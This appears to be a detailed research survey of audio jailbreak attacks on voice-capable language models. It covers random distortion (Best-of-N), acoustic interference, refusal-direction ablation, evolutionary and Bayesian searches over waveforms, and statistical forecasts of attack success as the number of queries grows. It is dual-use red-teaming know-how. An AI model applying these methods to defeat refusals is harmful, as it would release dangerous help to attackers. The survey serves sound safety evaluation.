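
Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack works by adding variance to the input and exploiting the randomness of the reply. The low reliability, the brittleness and the failure to find a general distortion support this conclusion. They also say that their results don't rule out some underlying structure. That caution is justified because a few recordings were fairly reliable, the classifiers did better than chance, and the six numbers describe only a narrow set of sounds.

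The kind of variation seems to matter as well as the amount. When Feng and colleagues attacked ten open models, varying the speaker's voice, accent, emotion and language worked about twice as often as processing the waveform. Some of those recordings were translations, so the words changed too, and the result can't be attributed to sound alone.

The best evidence for structure comes from a different kind of attack. In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired a typed harmful prompt with a harmless spoken sentence, such as a request for immediate help, generated in many synthetic voices. Some voices made Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, more likely to comply with prompts that had been failing. The added speech reduced the success rate of prompts that already worked well. Pitch, speed, emotional tone and the speaker's apparent gender best separated the effective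 voices from the ineffective ones.

Results on GPT-4o's audio model weaken the case that some voices work better than others. The success rate was 76% with the 30 voices that Wang and colleagues had ranked highest, 68% with the 30 lowest, and 71% with ordinary synthetic speech. All three also gave the attacker more attempts at prompts that had failed as text. Much of the gain on GPT-4o may therefore have come from retrying with varied input, as random distortion does.

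### How sound reaches the refusal

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) asked whether a spoken refusal depends on the part of a speech-native model that handles audio or on the underlying text model, which has already learned to refuse harmful requests. They recorded the internal states of five open models during harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference between the two at various points. They then removed that difference and measured how much less likely the model's first word was to come from an opening like "I'm sorry" rather than one like "Sure".

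On Qwen2.5-Omni, removing this difference at layer 16 of the text model's 28 layers lowered this score from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the corresponding difference where the sound enters the text model changed the score by only 0.013. A difference computed from typed requests had almost the same effect on spoken ones, so the model seems to use much of the same mechanism to refuse both. The other four models showed a similar pattern in their middle and later layers.

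The size of the effect is less certain, because it fell to about a quarter when Foo and Lee used more naturally worded harmless requests for comparison. A lower score also didn't always change the answer. The intervention turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful replies, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

Wang and colleagues found that sound can affect this refusal mechanism. Adding speech to the input made the model less likely to open with a refusal and moved its later layers away from the states associated with refusing. When they copied internal states from a run with the added speech into a run without it, the tendency to refuse collapsed. Copying states in the other direction restored it. Random distortion could plausibly work in a similar way, if each version of a recording produces a slightly different state in the later layers and a few of those states cross the boundary between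 refusing and complying. Neither team tested random distortions of a spoken request, so this explanation of Best-of-N remains a conjecture.

One reason the boundary may be weak is that developers did much of the safety training on text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) suggests that some encoders place speech in a region of the text model's input space that this training covered poorly. Its evidence comes from retraining open models on harmless data. In Audio Flamingo 3, which passes speech through an extra compression stage, retraining on speech damaged refusal in a way that retraining on text did not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has no such stage, retraining on text did more damage than retraining on speech.

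Newer commercial models may have less of this weakness. In one test in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), Gemini models refused requests more often as audio than as text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of the time on clean recordings. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused nearly every clean recording in 2024, and random distortion still eventually succeeded on 59% of the requests.

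## Gradient-free search over the waveform

Best-of-N starts from the original recording on every attempt and doesn't use the earlier replies. A gradient-free search scores each recording, then spends its next queries on variations of those that scored well. It doesn't need the model's gradients, so in principle an attacker with only API access can use it. Researchers have used it successfully against speech-to-text systems. There is little evidence that it beats random distortion on commercial voice models, mainly because most replies to a harmful request are similar refusals, which give the search little basis for scoring one recording above another.

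### Four kinds of search

An evolutionary search scores a population of recordings, discards the worst and builds a new generation from the rest by mixing pairs and adding small random changes. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so a rough score is enough if it differs between candidates. The number of queries is the population size times the number of generations. Both tend to grow with the number of adjustable values, because a random change to many values at once rarely improves most of them. CMA-ES, a widely used version, draws each generation from a bell curve and estimates which values should change together. This requires 21 variances and covariances for six distortion settings, and about two billion for the 64,000 samples of a four-second recording.

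Gradient estimation changes one value slightly and measures how much the score moves:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S(x + \delta e_i) - S(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $x$ is the waveform, $S$ is the score, and $\delta e_i$ is a small change of size $\delta$ to sample $i$ alone. The score has to be precise, because dividing by a small $\delta$ magnifies any randomness in it. Each sample needs its own query. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, calculate that a single estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, and the search needs a new estimate at every step. Testing a random selection of samples, or changing them all at once in a random direction, takes fewer queries per estimate, but the estimates are rougher and the search usually needs more steps.

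An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient directly. Krishnan and colleagues took 1,000 gradient steps to optimise audio against open models. Estimating 1,000 gradients one audio sample at a time would take about 64 million queries for a four-second clip.

Bayesian optimisation is designed for problems that allow few queries. After each query, it updates a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the settings, then tries settings that look promising. It tolerates noisy scores but relies on similar settings having similar scores. It also works best with few settings, because the number of combinations grows quickly. At ten levels each, two settings give 100 combinations and six give a million. An attacker would therefore use it to choose a few distortion settings rather than to adjust individual audio samples.

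Some searches need to know only whether each attempt succeeded. A failed attempt doesn't show which direction to try next, so the program starts from a recording that already succeeds and moves it towards an innocent-sounding clip, keeping a change only if the recording still succeeds. The more values there are to adjust, the more directions the program may have to try before it finds a change it can keep.

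### Origins in speech recognition

Researchers designed the speech recognition attacks to make a machine transcribe something different from what a person hears. The table shows how much feedback each attack used.

| Study | Target | Feedback | Search budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Single-word classifier | Probability of each word | 500 generations | 87% |
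| Taori and colleagues, 2018 | DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser | Probability of each character | 3,000 generations, or about 300,000 queries | 35% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | Five commercial speech-to-text services | Whether the transcript matched | 30,000 queries, or 10,000 for Google | 100% |

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used 500 one-second clips of words such as "yes" and "stop", and tried to make a classifier label each clip as each of nine other words. Its evolutionary search scored recordings by the probability the classifier gave the target word, so it could detect progress long before the label changed. The search succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases, typically in 37 seconds on a desktop computer. Listeners still heard the original word 89% of the time. The paper reports generations rather than queries, and each generation required a query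 for every recording in the population.

DeepSpeech was harder to attack because it can transcribe any phrase. Taori and colleagues chose two random words as the target for each of 100 clips. They used an evolutionary search until the transcript was within two characters of the target, then switched to gradient estimation on 100 randomly chosen samples per round. Only 35% of the final transcripts matched the target exactly, but the average transcript was 2.3 characters off.

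The attack used much more information than a commercial API usually returns, although DeepSpeech is described as a black box in the paper's title. DeepSpeech produces a probability for each of 28 characters 50 times a second, or about 7,000 numbers for a five-second clip. The researchers used these to calculate how likely the system was to output the target phrase. The figure of 300,000 queries comes from a later comparison by Zheng and colleagues and works out to 100 queries per generation.

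Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, attacked speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. They used only the final transcript, and only to check whether it matched a command such as "open the door". The search began with synthetic speech of the command, which the service already transcribed correctly, and moved the waveform towards an unrelated song or sentence while keeping the transcript the same. Because the waveform contained so many samples, the program split them into groups and ran a simplified version of CMA-ES on each group in turn.

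The 100% success rate overstates how well the method finds attacks, because every search started from one that already worked. Five rival methods that also used only the final decision had the same success rate on all ten commands on every service. The methods differed in how well they disguised the command. With the new method, the original clip was on average about 27 times as powerful as the added sound, compared with about 7 times for the best rival. The experiment shows that tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers are enough to improve a working attack, but not that they are enough to find one.

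### Why a refusal is weak feedback

Even without probabilities, a program can measure progress from a transcript by counting the characters that differ from the target. If the target is "open the door", "open the store" is closer than "hope and glory". A voice model, however, might give the same short refusal to a recording that almost worked and to one that had no chance.

If 1% of attempts succeed, a yes-or-no verdict gives the attacker at most 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that information comes from the rare successes.

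Starting from a successful recording, as Zheng and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker already has the harmful answer. Disguising the recording would be useful only if someone else might hear it, for instance if the attacker played it near another person's phone. Success is also much less stable than a transcript. The typical successful Best-of-N recording worked again only about 2% of the time, so a search would wrongly reject many good changes. The search would also send a long series of nearly identical recordings, which a provider might detect.

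The cost of comparing distortions is easy to calculate. Suppose one distortion works 1% of the time on a request and another works 2% of the time. An attacker wants to know which is better, accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of queries needed for each distortion is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

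where $p_1$ is 0.01 and $p_2$ is 0.02. The comparison takes about 4,600 queries in total, while random sampling with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds after 100 attempts on average. Knowing the better distortion would reduce that average to 50. The attacker would have to reuse it on more than 90 other requests to recover the cost, and it would have to work equally well on all of them.

A search can work with weaker evidence than a scientist would accept. Picking the better of two distortions four times out of five takes only about 210 queries per distortion. But that is about 420 queries in total, and the method the search is meant to improve on needs only 100.

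Large differences in success rate take far fewer queries to detect. An attacker could tell a distortion that works half the time from one that works 1% of the time after about ten queries each. If random sampling succeeded once in a million attempts, even a search that needs many queries might be worthwhile, but yes-or-no feedback would be almost useless until the first success.

The calculation also fails when the attacker can score each reply on a continuous scale. If the average scores for two distortions differ by half a standard deviation, the same standard of evidence takes only about 63 queries per distortion. Token probabilities could provide such a score, but a query-only attacker doesn't have them, so the alternative is to derive a score from the words of the reply.

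### Searching for one distortion that works on many requests

Hughes and colleagues tried two automated searches for a universal distortion, one that would work on many requests. This is a sensible goal because an attacker could reuse the distortion on later requests without repeating the search. Both searches used only queries and scored each distortion by the share of requests it got the model to answer. Hughes and colleagues don't name the model in their description of the experiments.

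The greedy search came before Best-of-N. Each round generated candidate distortions, tested them on spoken requests and added the best one to those already chosen. Of the 60 requests in the training set, 20 were plain and 40 used wording from PAIR and TAP, two methods in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies. With 50 candidates per round, the success rate rose moderately and levelled off after 12 rounds. If each round tested every candidate on all 60 requests, the 12 rounds took 36,000 queries.

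The gains disappeared on new requests, and in most versions of the experiment the final combination did worse on the validation set than no distortion at all. Luck could explain much of the gain in training. If 50 candidates all had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 32% on 60 requests by chance, and a greedy search would keep it as an improvement. The search may also have found distortions that suited the particular requests used in training. Applying the distortions to only part of each recording didn't help much.

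CMA-ES did no better when Hughes and colleagues tried it. The algorithm drew a population of distortions from a normal distribution, tested each one on a batch of requests, and shifted the distribution towards the settings with higher success rates. They ran it on three sets of borderline requests, which succeeded 40% to 60% of the time under repeated sampling. The success rate fluctuated without trending upward on any of the sets.

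Noise could explain this result. Telling a 50% success rate from 55% takes about 1,600 replies per distortion, so a modest improvement would be hard to see with small batches. A shortage of successes can't explain it, because a verdict is most informative when success and failure are about equally likely. Hughes and colleagues call the result preliminary and attribute it only to their current implementation. They think access to token probabilities would give the search a more robust signal.

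Experiments with gradients suggest that universal sounds exist, at least for open models. Krishnan and colleagues optimised audio to accompany eight typed harmful requests and tested it on 480 others. Optimised music alone had a high success rate on Qwen2-Audio. On all four open models, optimising a typed suffix and the audio together worked better than optimising either alone. CMA-ES's failure to find a universal sound therefore doesn't show that none exists. The gradient attack could change every sample of the waveform, while the search on spoken requests could change only a few distortion settings.

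Even with gradients, the audio-only attacks were consistently weaker than the text-only ones. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the speech encoder dampens small changes to the waveform. If commercial encoders do the same, a query-only search would have to find larger changes with much less information to guide it.

### A score based on how refusals sound

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, computed a graded score from the model's replies alone. They used a language model to measure how similar each reply was in meaning to a set of typical refusals, and searched for audio distortions that lowered the similarity. They tested GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their public APIs, along with several open models.

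Song and colleagues started with AJailBench, a benchmark of 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud by synthetic voices. Their search combined seven kinds of distortion but adjusted only two numbers, one to select the set of distortions and one to set their strength. After ten initial trials, a form of Bayesian optimisation concentrated on settings similar to those that had scored best. They used human ratings and automatic transcripts to limit the distortions and keep the words intelligible.

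Reducing the problem to two numbers keeps the search small, but it may put unrelated sets of distortions side by side, because all 127 sets that the seven distortions can form are placed along a single line. Bayesian optimisation then gets less information from neighbouring points. The paper doesn't give the total number of queries per recording.

The results depend on the measure. The table compares the commercial models' replies to the original recordings with their replies to the optimised ones.

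| Measure | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, optimised | Gemini 2.0 Flash, original | Gemini 2.0 Flash, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without a refusal phrase | 23.5% | 31.4% | 61.1% | 73.7% |
| Replies that a judge said violated policy | 35.0% | 24.9% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average relevance, from 1 to 5 | 2.80 | 2.63 | 3.27 | 2.88 |

Song and colleagues use the first measure as their attack success rate, and by that measure the search worked. But after the search, the judge found fewer policy violations and relevance fell, both on these two models and on the three open models in the same comparison. The search probably produced more confused or off-topic replies, which score well because they don't resemble a refusal, even though they don't help the attacker.

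The evidence against the attack is also inconclusive. The judge's average harmfulness rating rose slightly on both commercial models. The original figures for policy violations, unlike the other original figures, match those for the full benchmark, so the apparent fall in violations may partly come from comparing different sets of prompts.

A more basic problem is that Song and colleagues compared their distorted recordings with undistorted ones. To show that the search helped, they would have needed to test random distortions with the same number of queries and judge both sets of replies by whether they gave harmful help. Without that test, the results show that distortion changed how the commercial models replied, but not that Bayesian optimisation chose better distortions than random selection would have.

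### Evolved background sounds

*ERIS* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) used an evolutionary search to mix a spoken request with everyday sounds. Each generation blended pairs of the best recordings and occasionally added another sound from a library of 33. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the search stopped when a reply scored 5. A final score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

They tested the attack on 100 harmful requests in a synthetic voice and compared it with Best-of-N on four open models.

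| Open model | Best-of-N | ERIS |
|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 48% | 94% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 59% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24% | 91% |
| Qwen-Audio | 75% | 100% |

On average, ERIS succeeded on 95% of requests and Best-of-N on 51%. The search needed only the models' replies and a judge, so an attacker could in principle run it through an API. But Zhang and Lin didn't test any commercial voice model, and they don't report the query budget for either method. ERIS's advantage could come from better use of the replies, more queries, or more effective background sounds.

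The DiVA results suggest that the budget may have limited Best-of-N's success rate. Best-of-N reached 87% on DiVA in the original 2024 experiment, with 7,200 attempts per request, but only 48% here. This evidence is indirect because the requests, voices and judging standards also differed. Feng and colleagues say that differences in models, budgets and criteria make it infeasible to compare published audio attacks directly.

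Another weakness is that the same judge, GPT-4o, both guided the search and determined whether it had succeeded, and Zhang and Lin describe no human review. A search guided this way can drift toward recordings that the judge wrongly scores as successes, which Best-of-N avoids because it doesn't use the scores to choose the next recording.

The five-point scale would probably help less against a model that nearly always refuses. If every recording scores 1, the program has no basis for choosing parents, and the search is no better than random sampling until one scores higher. Open models often give partly harmful replies from the start, so the program has different scores to choose between. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o's replies were on average much closer to standard refusals than those of any other model, so a search against it would probably start with more tied scores.

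The results also give little reason to expect a recording evolved on an open model to transfer to a commercial one. The background sounds most common in successful recordings differed between the four models, even between Qwen-Audio and its successor.

Searching over the wording makes better use of the target's replies than searching over the waveform, because a language model can read a refusal and suggest a different way to ask. Peng and colleagues describe a black-box version of AdvWave, an attack by Mintong Kang and colleagues that otherwise relies on gradients. In this version, which needs only queries to the target, a second language model rewrites the prompt using a record of earlier prompts and their evaluations, and a speech synthesiser reads the new prompt aloud.

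## How success grows with the number of queries

Testers have to stop at some point, usually after a few thousand attempts per request, but an attacker can keep going. Researchers have therefore looked for a formula that predicts the success rate for more attempts than anyone has tried. The formula is simple for a single request, but predicting the average over many requests is harder because some need thousands of times as many attempts as others.

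### A single request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within } N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 300 give about 95%. In general, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance of success. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

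The formula holds if the attacker draws a new random distortion for each query, because then only the average chance of success matters, but it fails if the attacker keeps resending one recording. For example, if only 1 in 15 recordings can ever succeed, sending one recording a hundred times has at most about a 7% chance of success, because the attacker has probably picked one that never works.

### Three requests

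Now suppose a test contains an easy request, a hard one and a very hard one, with $p$ equal to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001.

| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 7,200 | 100% | 99.9% | 7% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

For each request, the attack goes from nearly certain to fail to nearly certain to succeed over a fairly narrow range in the number of attempts. The average success rate across requests rises much more slowly, because once the attack has succeeded on the easier requests, further gains depend on the harder ones. The first 10 attempts raise the average by 22 percentage points, while going from 7,200 attempts to 100,000 raises it by only 19.

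The average value of $p$ in this example is 3.4%. Using that average in the formula predicts 97% success after 100 attempts, but the true average is 37%. The prediction is too high because the average value of $p$ comes almost entirely from the easy request, which needs no more attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) likewise shows that using the mean probability can overstate average success over repeated attempts at reasoning problems.

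Assuming that every request is equally hard would also seriously overestimate success against real voice models. Roughly 1% of randomly distorted recordings worked on Gemini 1.5, which under that assumption would imply 98% success after 400 attempts. The measured success rates after 7,200 attempts were only 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues plotted success against the number of attempts for text, pictures and speech, and found that one kind of curve fitted most models:

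$$-\log S(N) = aN^{-b}$$

Here $S(N)$ is the attack success rate after $N$ attempts, and the logarithm is natural. The left side is 0 when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls, so a rate of 50% gives 0.69 and 5% gives 3.

The constant $a$ is the value of the left side after one attempt, so a model with a larger $a$ is harder to break at first. The constant $b$ sets how quickly the left side falls as attempts increase. If $b$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve it. With $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, which are only the starting values for the paper's fitting program, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt, 22% after 10, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 81% after 7,200. In the fitted results, $b$ was similar for many models and $a$ varied widely.

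The paper reports success rates for typed text at several query counts, so readers can check the power law against them. If it held exactly, the last two columns of this table would match.

| Model, typed text | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | b from 100 to 1,000 | b from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
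| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The match is good for three of the four models, but success against Claude 3 Opus levels off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to false alarms that ended some runs early.

The researchers then fitted the law to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final rate. The predictions were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for speech and 6.3 points for pictures, both at 7,200 attempts, and by 4.4 points for text at 10,000 attempts.

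These forecasts are useful, but less impressive than they may look. Assuming no growth after 1,000 attempts would have given an average error of about 15 percentage points for the six text models with published rates, and the power law removes roughly two-thirds of that error. The speech forecasts also extended to only about seven times as many attempts as the data covered, so they don't show how accurate a forecast for a million attempts would be.

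### Why the forecasts came out low

The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the bootstrap, the reshuffling they used to reduce the effect of luck.

The researchers made attempts at each request until one succeeded or the budget ran out. They then shuffled the order of each request's attempts, recorded where any success fell, and averaged the results over 100 shuffles. If a request first succeeded at attempt 40, for example, a shuffle could move that success anywhere from 1 to 40, so it would count as a success within 10 attempts a quarter of the time.

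A request that never succeeded has only failures to reshuffle, so it fails in every reshuffled run. The method therefore treats it as impossible, with $p = 0$, which is often wrong. A request with $p = 0.001$ has a 37% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed within 7,200. Treating such requests as impossible makes the curve flatten as it approaches 1,000 attempts, so the fitted $b$ is too small and the forecast too low.

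Hughes and colleagues tried giving each unbroken request a small probability instead of zero, drawn at random between the lowest probability among the broken requests and about a thirtieth of that. This reduced the forecast error for typed text from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for text in pictures, the new forecasts were too high by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The right probability for an unbroken request depends on the model's robustness, which is what the forecast is meant to estimate.

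Reshuffling probably also makes the success rates at smaller budgets too high. Each run stops at its first success, so the success is always last in the list, and a new order can only move it earlier. For example, a request with $p = 0.001$ has a true chance of success of 10% within 100 attempts, but reshuffled lists from a 7,200-attempt run would put it at about 28% on average. The final rates are unaffected, because a new order can't change whether a list contains a success. The curve is therefore probably too flat, which would also pull forecasts down.

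At 500 attempts, distorted speech succeeded on at least three times as many requests as the plain recording. If the distorted results came from reshuffled 7,200-attempt runs, this ratio overstates the benefit of distortion.

### From exponentials to a power law

The chance that a single request has failed on every query falls exponentially with the number of queries, but the average over requests seems to follow a power law, which falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to requests with a very small chance of success per query, $p$. Six of the paper's ten authors had also worked on the Best-of-N study.

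Let $f(p)$ describe how common each value of $p$ is among the requests. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is

$$1 - S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

For large $N$, the term $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$. It is near 0 when $p$ is much larger than $1/N$ and near 1 when $p$ is much smaller. After 1,000 attempts, for example, most of the surviving requests have a $p$ of around 0.001 or less. Only the shape of $f$ near zero therefore matters. If $f(p)$ is close to $C p^{b-1}$ there, for some constant $C$, then

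$$1 - S(N) \approx C \int_0^\infty e^{-pN} p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that depends only on $b$. When success is close to 100%, $-\log S(N)$ is almost the same as $1 - S(N)$, so this is the fitted law with $a = C\,\Gamma(b)$.

In the derivation, the share of requests whose success probability per attempt is below some small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$. If $b$ is 0.3, making $x$ ten times smaller halves that share, so ten times as many attempts halve the number of requests that have not yet succeeded.

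The result requires independent attempts, a fixed $p$ for each request, and a distribution that stays close to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild assumptions, so an average that follows a power law at large $N$ implies a distribution of this shape. Both results concern large $N$, when few requests remain unbroken, so they don't explain why the curve is already straight when most requests are unbroken, as in the early attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

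The theory accounts for one exception, the text model Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why other models have the right distribution. One suggestion is that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varying difficulty. If so, $b$ partly reflects HarmBench, not only the model, and a test containing only weapons requests could produce a different curve.

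### Forecasting from 100 attempts

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting a straight line to the logarithms forecasts poorly. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. A short run may also end before the curve starts to follow a power law. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how $p$ is distributed across requests and calculate the curve from that. They also devote more of their attempts to the hardest requests, which largely determine success when the number of attempts is large.

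Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. Their paper is separate from the audio study by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make $n$ attempts at every request and count the successes.
2. Find the beta distribution that best explains the counts. This is a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
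3. Use the fitted distribution to predict the success rate at a larger budget, $N$.

SABER relies on the assumption that each request has a fixed $p$, that attempts are independent, and that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution. The number of successes on each request then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. At large budgets, the predicted success rate is

$$S(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

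so $\alpha$ plays the same role as $b$. The version that worked best in most cases starts from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and needs only $\alpha$:

$$S(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The share that still fails should then fall from 30% to about 12% after 1,000 attempts and 5% after 7,200, for success rates of about 88% and 95%.

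SABER's advantage over simpler methods comes from how it handles requests with no successes. Its fitted distribution allows for a range of small values of $p$, so SABER doesn't set $p$ to zero for these requests.

The researchers tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three text attacks, two models and two automatic judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request without stopping at the first success, which avoids the reshuffling bias. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. This is the average of the twelve errors in the paper's results, although its introduction gives 1.25. A naive forecast, which put each request's observed success rate into the single-request formula, was wrong by 12.04 points.

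The attack most like Best-of-N on speech randomly changes the letters of a typed request. Its success was harder to forecast than that of the other two attacks.

| Model | Judge | Naive forecast | SABER forecast | Measured at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
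| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

SABER's average error over these four rows is 2.8 points. The largest error, 6.1 points, came where the beta distribution was a doubtful fit. The distribution passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

The method also shows why a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that defeats refusals. By 15 attempts, the random changes did better.

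Feng and colleagues tested SABER only on text and list other media as future work, so its accuracy on speech is unknown. It could suit audio, where each attempt is slow, because it needs few attempts and still works with fewer requests. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. SABER also allows the number of attempts to vary between requests, so someone could in principle apply it to the 2024 audio runs.

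### Does the exponent stay the same?

Biroli argues that the exponent is not fixed. In tests with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 typed requests, the exponent for how fast the share of unbroken requests shrinks rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. At an exponent of 2, ten times as many attempts leave a hundredth as many requests unbroken. More attempts therefore helped far more than a fit to the early results would have predicted.

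Biroli explains this with a different distribution of difficulty, in which the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than in a beta distribution, and the exponent keeps growing with $N$. When fitted to 100 variations, this distribution typically predicted the unbroken share at larger budgets to within a factor of 1.2 on both models tested, while the beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. These errors are smaller in percentage points when few requests remain unbroken. If the true unbroken share is 1%, a forecast of 2% is off by a factor of two but only one percentage point.

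Halder and colleagues reported that the power law eventually gives way to faster, exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's own exponential curve, as happens in the three-request example after about 10,000 attempts.

These results are weak evidence about the exponent for GPT-4o or Gemini, because they come mostly from noise added inside open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, at a strength chosen so that 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded. But the steady exponents in the Best-of-N study aren't strong evidence against a drift, because reshuffling flattens the curve and could hide one.

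### Would enough attempts break any request?

Hughes and colleagues write that the trends suggest Best-of-N "may eventually jailbreak any target request", but that this needs to be confirmed at much larger budgets. The power law can't show whether it is true, because $aN^{-b}$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows for any positive $a$ and $b$, which makes the predicted success rate approach 100%. The beta distribution has the same property, because it gives no request a $p$ of exactly zero.

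Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed:

$$S(N) \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

If $\pi$ is 10%, success levels off at 90%, however many attempts the attacker makes. In a short run, this curve is hard to distinguish from one that slowly climbs to 100%.

At temperature 1, a language model normally gives every possible reply some probability, so $p$ may never be exactly zero for the model alone. It could be zero for a commercial service, which can also block requests with a fixed rule or a filter. Testing can't distinguish zero from a very small probability. After 7,200 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 0.04%, which could mean one in 3,000 or one in a trillion. With stricter judging in Biroli's tests, up to 43 of the 400 requests had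 still not succeeded after 10,000 variations.

Even if every request would eventually succeed, the attacker might need an impractical number of attempts. If the 59% success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro on speech kept rising along a power law with $b = 0.3$, reaching 95% would take about 17 million attempts per request, and the cost would deter most attackers. If the exponent grew with $N$, as Biroli found for text, reaching 95% would take far fewer attempts.

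Judge errors also accumulate with $N$, and on an impossible request they produce the same curve as real success. A forecast based on unchecked verdicts could therefore predict the judge's error rate rather than the rate of harmful replies. People who checked a sample of the replies flagged by Biroli's main judge agreed with only 14% of the verdicts, compared with 79% for the stricter HarmBench judge. Human review largely removes this problem from the final rates in the Best-of-N study.

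The formulas also fail when the outcome of one attempt affects the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that learn from earlier replies, which rules out most searches over the waveform. Such an attack might raise $p$ over time, so a forecast from its early attempts would be too low. If the provider notices the attack, $p$ falls instead. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, but has an 87% chance if the provider closes the account after 200.

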